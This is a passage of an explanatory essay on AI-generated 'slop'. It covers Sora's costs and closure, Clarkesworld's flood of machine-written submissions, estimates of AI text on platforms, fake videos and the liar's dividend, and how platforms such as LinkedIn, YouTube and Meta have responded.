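Read replies that Alexander is using AI to expose taste as a way of looking down on ordinary people. Read has some sympathy with this suspicion of taste, since people have used it to exclude others. But he thinks that anyone who gives up judgment and goes only by what people choose ends up, like a language model, "taking the safest and least surprising path".

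The game designer Frank Lantz replied to Read and Alexander in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*. He likes Read's point about reproductions but thinks it is part of a larger one. He sees art as a "project" in which each work responds to earlier works and to an audience tired of formulas, so a picture without its context is missing much of its meaning. He agrees with Alexander that the art world is full of arbitrary signals, and notes that artists such as Duchamp and Warhol made this their subject. But he still thinks corniness is a real problem rather than just a status game.

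Lantz's most useful addition is about taste. He says people sometimes decide they want to like something, learn how to approach it, and find that their preferences either change or don't. A test taken on one afternoon records people's preferences at that moment, and a feed does the same many times a day. This is a better defense of taste than Read's because it doesn't depend on most people having bad taste. But it is hard to test, and Lantz admits he hasn't yet found a way to put it that would convince a skeptic like Alexander.

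The craze for Studio Ghibli pictures in spring 2025 is an awkward case for Read's title. Users of a new version of ChatGPT turned their photos into frames in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki. Read (2025) called the pictures slop and thought it "damning" that OpenAI's most visible product, apart from homework help, was a $20-a-month photo filter. Yet he attributed much of their appeal to Ghibli's reputation for craft and integrity, which the studio had kept while remaining just as popular. He thought that seeing yourself as a character from *The Simpsons* is much less moving, after so many seasons and bootleg T-shirts. So people clearly do like some good art, and the slop got much of its value from that art. The artist Reid Southern, whom Read quotes, feared that endless copies would use that value up.

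### Sora and the cost of a video

Many of the Ghibli pictures were of users and their families, and OpenAI's next attempt at mass entertainment relied on the same attraction. The Sora app, launched on September 30, 2025, had a feed like TikTok's in which every video was AI-generated. Its "cameos" feature let users put themselves into videos and give friends permission to use their likeness.

In *Can OpenAI build a social network?*, Read worried about what realistic fakes would do to trust in video, but his main interest was the business. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, the great majority of whom paid nothing. OpenAI expected revenue of about $12.7 billion that year, while Meta had taken in $164 billion the year before, nearly all of it from advertising. OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason to want its own feed.

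The difficulty was the cost of making the videos. On Instagram or TikTok, users bear that cost, and the platform pays very little to store a video and show it again. On Sora, OpenAI paid the inference cost, the cost of the computing needed to run the model, each time a user asked for a clip. The makers of Facebook slop had kept their own cost per item close to zero because someone else paid to run the image generators they used, and OpenAI was now in that position.

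An analyst's estimate in Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* put a ten-second clip at about $1.30. What that means for the business depends on how many people watch it. If advertisers paid $2 per thousand views, the clip would have to reach 650 people to cover the cost of generating it:

- 10 views, in a group of friends: 13 cents a view, and 2 cents of advertising in total
- 650 views: 0.2 cents a view, and $1.30 of advertising
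- 1 million views: almost nothing per view, and $2,000 of advertising

Clips with a mass audience could easily pay for themselves. But Read thought Sora had beaten Vibes, Meta's similar app, because people enjoyed seeing themselves and their friends and were much less interested in slop made by strangers. Those personal clips lose money. Jake Paul, a YouTuber and boxer who let anyone use his likeness, was a partial exception because his face soon filled the main feed, but one celebrity is not enough to sustain a social network.

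Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the economics were "completely unsustainable". The Decoder's *OpenAI moves Sora to paid model, discovers concept of paying for content* reports that the company began charging for extra videos because 30 free ones a day was too many. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives a later allowance of about five a day. At $1.30 per video, someone who used all five every day would cost OpenAI $195 a month, nearly ten times the price of a basic ChatGPT subscription.

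Estimates of the total cost vary. Forbes, cited by Futurism, put it at about $15 million a day, which would mean more than 11 million clips a day. The Wall Street Journal later reported about $1 million a day, according to The Decoder. The lower figure seems more plausible for most of the app's life, since its audience peaked at only about a million and then fell to around 500,000.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product became unavailable on April 26, according to a notice OpenAI added to its launch post, *Sora 2 is here*. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the closure also ended a $1 billion deal with Disney. 404 Media notes that Disney had not yet let anyone make videos with its characters.

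Read described two possible futures, one in which OpenAI became another Meta and one in which "the economic logic of the tech itself" defeated it. He did not commit to either, so he should not get credit for a prediction, but the costs he identified were a large part of what went wrong with Sora. He wrote less about two other causes. First, the fun of putting friends in videos wore off quickly. Contributors to Tech Policy Press teased each other with a handful of clips and then lost interest. Second, OpenAI had better uses for its chips. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a general shortage of computing power and a company turning toward business products. Even if Sora had covered its costs, OpenAI might have closed it if it could earn more by using the same chips to generate code.

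None of this means people had tired of endless feeds. In *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and scrolled for three hours one Saturday. OpenAI may not have given up on video, either. Later in 2026, the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. A video model sold to film studios or advertisers would avoid the problem Read described, because the customer would pay for each clip.

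Vibes, which Read thought the less attractive app, was still growing as Sora declined. Meta began testing it as a separate app in February 2026, starting in Brazil and Mexico, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta cited "strong early traction", but TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos* notes that the company gave no user numbers. The growth of Vibes may mean that Read underestimated the appeal of watching strangers' AI videos, or equally that Meta can afford to run an experiment for longer because of its advertising income.

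### Liking and buying

People give a feed a few seconds of attention or a blind test a rating, but they pay for 3D models on CGTrader, a marketplace used by game developers, film editors and hobbyists with 3D printers. According to *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026), the company reported in August 2026 that one in six models on the site was AI-generated, but that these brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. On those figures, the average human-made model earned about 18 times as much as the average AI-generated one.

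Some of that gap may come from timing or price. AI uploads were growing faster than AI purchases, so a lot of the models had probably not been on sale for long. CGTrader also has an interest in reassuring the people who make models by hand. But its customers also had practical complaints. In its survey, 20% said they had tried AI and found it not good enough, and only 4% of those buying models for 3D printing said it worked well.

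Somebody who buys a 3D model needs to use it, and a part that looks right on the screen may not print. A picture in a feed is free and only has to please the viewer for a moment. Read's account of kitsch fits pictures in a feed much better than 3D models, which helps explain why slop can draw huge audiences on Facebook and still be very hard to sell.

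## What does slop do to the places where people look for information?

Clarkesworld had trouble with cheats before ChatGPT existed. In *A Concerning Trend*, Clarke (2023) says people began sending him plagiarized stories early in the pandemic. At first they changed the author's name, and later they used software to reword the text. One submission from 2021 was a mangled copy of a 1956 story by Raymond F. Jones. According to Newser's *Sci-Fi Publisher Overwhelmed With AI Submissions*, Clarke saw about ten such cases a month. After ChatGPT came out, he banned about 120 people in January 2023 and more than 500 in the first twenty days of February.

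When he wrote about the problem on February 15, 38% of that month's submissions had ended in a ban. On February 20, more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and he stopped accepting new ones. He said in a news report, which a user reposted on RallyPoint, that the magazine had by then received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, which makes about 42% machine-written.

Clarkesworld already paid well and accepted submissions from anyone, but producing a story to send became easier. Suppose an editor needs five minutes to reject a bad story. Rejecting five hundred takes almost 42 hours, a full working week, while each sender may have spent a minute typing a prompt. The senders lose nothing when they are rejected, and the magazine gets no more good stories for the extra work.

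Clarke disliked the obvious remedies. A fee for each submission would make bulk sending expensive again, but he thought it would shut out too many genuine authors, as Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) reports. Detection software sometimes flagged human writing and missed AI writing, and he thought no short-fiction magazine could afford it. One company sold both a detector and a tool for evading detection. Other editors might block whole countries or invite only writers they knew, and he worried about how that would affect new and international authors.

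### How the magazine copes

Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023. Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, counts 14,805 submissions for 2025, about 130 a month more than the year before. He excludes the AI-generated stories that led to bans but includes those he only suspected of AI help or AI translation. These suspected stories also increased by about 130 a month, so they seem to account for all of the growth. The first waves were wholly AI-generated and came from outside the United States. Now more stories are partly AI-generated, and the United States is the main source.

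In a post from May 2025, Clarke explains that an automated check, which he wrote and keeps having to change, moves suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads. He bans an author only if he is certain, and if he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for next time. When the check has caught a human writer by mistake, he puts the story back in the main queue, and the magazine has published some of these. The mistake delays the story by a few hours to a couple of weeks.

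This system has got the magazine through surges much worse than the one that closed it. It doesn't save any time, but it protects the other readers' attention by giving the extra work to Clarke, who accepts it so that the magazine can stay open to unknown writers. The magazine also used to hold short submission periods in other languages, with good results, but it has suspended them for now because of the work of dealing with AI.

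Other magazines have had similar trouble. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley* reports that the magazine received 2,800 stories in a two-week submission period and names AI as a big reason. Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) says that The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction also temporarily closed to submissions, a few months after Clarkesworld, and that some editors then turned to writers they already trusted. Clarke had feared this, but Wildhouse is a small press writing from memory, so its account is weak evidence of a trend.

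Clarkesworld's reputation suffered too. In spring 2025, people who searched for the magazine on Google saw an AI-written summary falsely claiming that the magazine published AI-generated stories. The summary was still there after more than a month, although even some Google employees had complained.

### Libraries, history videos and training data

Public libraries have a version of Clarke's problem. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library* explains that libraries using the ebook service Hoopla had to take its entire catalog and pay for whatever their patrons borrowed, while its competitor OverDrive let librarians choose the titles. A Hoopla library could therefore pay for an AI-generated book that no librarian had looked at. In an article about Read's feature, Tangermann also mentions AI-generated academic papers, invented authors on once-reputable websites, and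 fake product reviews. Shoppers now have to judge whether a review is real before relying on it.

*AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) is the broadest survey of such harms. It is the proceedings of a workshop that Columbia University held in March 2026 for 20 people from technology companies, universities, journalism and advocacy groups. It distinguishes direct harms, such as a scam that starts with an AI picture, from gradual harms that accumulate across many posts and that nobody can trace to a single one.

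History videos on YouTube are one of their examples of the gradual kind. A channel called Sleepless Historian got 2.3 million views for a long AI-narrated video about how medieval peasants survived cold nights. Pete Kelly, who makes history videos by hand, says somebody can now do in a day what takes him six months, but without the accuracy. Another established creator, the French Whisperer, reported losing about 60% of his views in a year and blames slop. He may be right, but a channel can lose viewers for many reasons, and only YouTube has the data to show what people watched instead.

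In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool researchers used to follow public posts on Facebook. Weedon and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a wider decline in information quality is uneven and hard to measure. Their report describes the possible harms well but contains little new measurement.

Slop can also affect new models that are trained on it. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when developers indiscriminately train models on text that older models wrote, rare kinds of content disappear irreversibly from the new models' output. A model produces an unusual phrase less often than people do, so the phrase is rarer in the next model's training data, and after several rounds it is gone. But in the experiments where models collapsed in this way, synthetic text had largely replaced the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse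 Inevitable?* (2024) that models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to the original human data. Companies can keep their old data and filter the new, so the risk looks manageable. A slow loss of variety would be harder to notice than a collapse, and it is largely unknown how far this has gone in commercial models.

### How much people see

The amount of AI text on the web is easier to estimate. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) analyzed about 490,000 English-language web pages with a detector called Open Pangram. In July 2026, one in ten of the 10,000 pages sampled showed significant signs of AI authorship, up from roughly 2% in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist then, so much of that 2% is probably detector error. More than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release showed these signs.

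A page can exist without anybody reading it, and a page written with AI isn't necessarily slop. Pangram, the company behind the detector, got closer to what people see by collecting posts that users of its browser extension had scanned. ThePrint puts the total at more than a million posts. These are the shares that Pangram judged to be fully AI-generated between April and June 2026, as given in The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*:

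| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

People who install an AI detector may well scan the posts they already suspect, which would make these figures too high. Pangram also sells detection, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The differences between platforms are probably more reliable than the figures themselves. For video, the radio station WCBM cites Kapwing's estimate that 21% to 33% of a new YouTube user's feed may be AI slop or "brainrot", meaning mindless videos, whether or not AI made them. A new account has no viewing history, so regular users may see much more or much less.

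None of these figures measure accuracy. The best recent evidence on that is the Canadian study of fake-news pages run largely from Vietnam. Lavigne and colleagues checked 5,894 posts from the network's Canadian-news pages and found that 54% (about 3,200) were false or unsupported. These posts typically took a real subject and added an invented quotation or statistic, or a dramatized story about it. They are hard to catch because a reader who checks whether the event happened will find that it did.

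The 54% applies to pages the researchers already knew belonged to a content farm, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of Facebook as a whole. It is also a share of posts, and the false ones may have reached more or fewer people than the others. The researchers counted reactions, comments and shares, but these don't measure belief, since a person can share a story in disbelief.

### Fake video and doubt about real video

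When Sora came out, Read worried that cheap, realistic video might mislead naive viewers. Worse, it would make everyone else too cynical to believe the kind of footage that people used to accept as proof of what had happened.

Weedon and colleagues describe an example of the first. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso spent late 2025 trying out AI videos on Facebook, including one of whales falling from the sky and another of lions attacking pedestrians in Paris. In December he used Sora 2 on his phone to make a news report about a coup in France, which got more than 12 million views. Meta refused to remove it even after the French president's office complained, and President Macron's public denunciation brought the page more followers. The video earned him about €7, and he then began selling lessons in how to make such videos.

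Nobody knows how many of those viewers believed it. Research on the 2024 elections, which Weedon and colleagues also cite, found that generative AI played little part in large-scale misinformation on the platforms. That was before Sora, though, and an invented coup could cause alarm even if few of its 12 million viewers believed it.

The evidence for the second effect is thinner. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, without labeling it. The changes made her look tearful and darkened her skin. Renée DiResta argued at the Columbia workshop that a year of cartoonish AI posts had made it easier for officials to dismiss the picture as just a meme. Her argument is plausible, but it is about people excusing a fake, and Read was worried about people rejecting something real.

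Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested something closer to Read's worry in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). In survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, they showed people real political scandals, followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it largely failed when they had seen a video. The experiments took place before a teenager could make a convincing news broadcast on a phone, so the result could easily be different now.

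Labels may not help much with either effect. Weedon and colleagues cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues in which telling people that AI had written a message changed who they thought wrote it but not how persuasive they found it. Platforms also sometimes put an AI label on genuine material, which gives people another reason to doubt what they see.

### What the platforms did

In October 2025, Newton observed in *How platforms are handling the slop backlash* that some companies were beginning to restrict AI-generated media. By the time his newsletter, Platformer, published *Notes on the third era of slop*, services were more clearly split between those restricting such material and those welcoming it.

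LinkedIn, which has the highest shares in the table above, is now among the restrictive platforms. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company announced the button in July 2026, after blocking billions of automated comment attempts in a few months. LinkedIn also removed its own "enhance your post" tool, which offered to rewrite people's posts with AI. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and that members were seeing 40% less of what LinkedIn classed as slop than a few weeks before.

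That is a large drop, and views are the right measure if the aim is to spare readers. But LinkedIn decides what counts as slop, and nobody outside the company can check the figure. A columnist in TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* thought the campaign was going well but still asked why the feed was full of slop. If a typical user had been seeing ten such posts a day, a 40% cut would leave six.

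Other companies have acted on payments, uploads or information for readers:

- YouTube stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels clearly engaged in automated slop production in mid-2025, and in early 2026 it announced plans to extend its anti-spam tools.
- Spotify said in July 2026 that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in twelve months.
- Substack added a Pangram feature that estimates how much of a post or comment is AI-written.
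- Reddit leaves the decision to each community, and many have banned slop.

Meta, by contrast, has embraced AI-generated content. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that it would define the next generation of social media, after posts from friends and then posts from professional creators. The difference seems to come from what each company sells. People use LinkedIn to find out about real employers and colleagues, and a feed of AI-written career advice doesn't help them do that. Somebody scrolling through Facebook for amusement may not care where a video came from. A company that restricts AI content could still change its policy to make more money. Shane Culloty, writing in the Columbia proceedings, points out that a music service could raise its profits by steering listeners toward its own AI tracks, for which it would owe no royalties.

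Banning AI material outright also has drawbacks. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, news organizations used two AI presenters, La Chama and El Pana, to read out the work of human journalists whom the government might otherwise have punished. A rule against AI-generated video would remove that program along with the fake coup video. YouTube's policy of withholding money from mass-produced videos is less likely to remove it, since the Venezuelan journalists weren't motivated by advertising revenue.

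### "Inevitable"

According to the headline on Read's 2024 feature, the slop problem was only going to get worse. That was right about volume. Pew's figures rose steeply, and WCBM reports that NewsGuard, which rates news websites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It is less certain that readers are worse off. Clarkesworld is open again, and LinkedIn's members see less slop than they did in early summer, if the company's figure is correct. A platform can reduce how much slop people see even while the total keeps growing, which the headline didn't account for.

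Read's own view was more qualified in 2026, when he wrote *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?* in response to a run of scandals about AI writing. The publisher Hachette had canceled the novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use, and The New York Times had dropped a freelancer whose AI-assisted book review repeated parts of one in the Guardian. At Fortune, an editor had produced more than 600 stories since the previous July, many of them with AI. Read was struck by how familiar all this sounded after 17 years in digital media. Online publications had rewarded speed and volume long before ChatGPT, and they already had plagiarism and hack work.

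He therefore thinks AI writing is inevitable in the way that Facebook's fake-news pages were, because it follows directly from the existing system. He doesn't mean that nobody can oppose it. As in his essay on the definition of slop, he suspects the feed is more to blame than the technology, and YouTube's change to its payments is consistent with that view.

A reader replied under the essay that producing endless nonsense at no marginal cost hardly continues what came before. What happened at the magazine Clarkesworld supports that point. Clarkesworld has no feed, and its payments don't depend on clicks. People had been trying to cheat it for years, and Clarke could deal with them. The incentive to cheat was much the same in February 2023, but cheating had become almost free. Read's explanation works well for a newsroom that already wanted more stories than its staff could write, but Clarkesworld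 had never wanted more submissions than it could handle.
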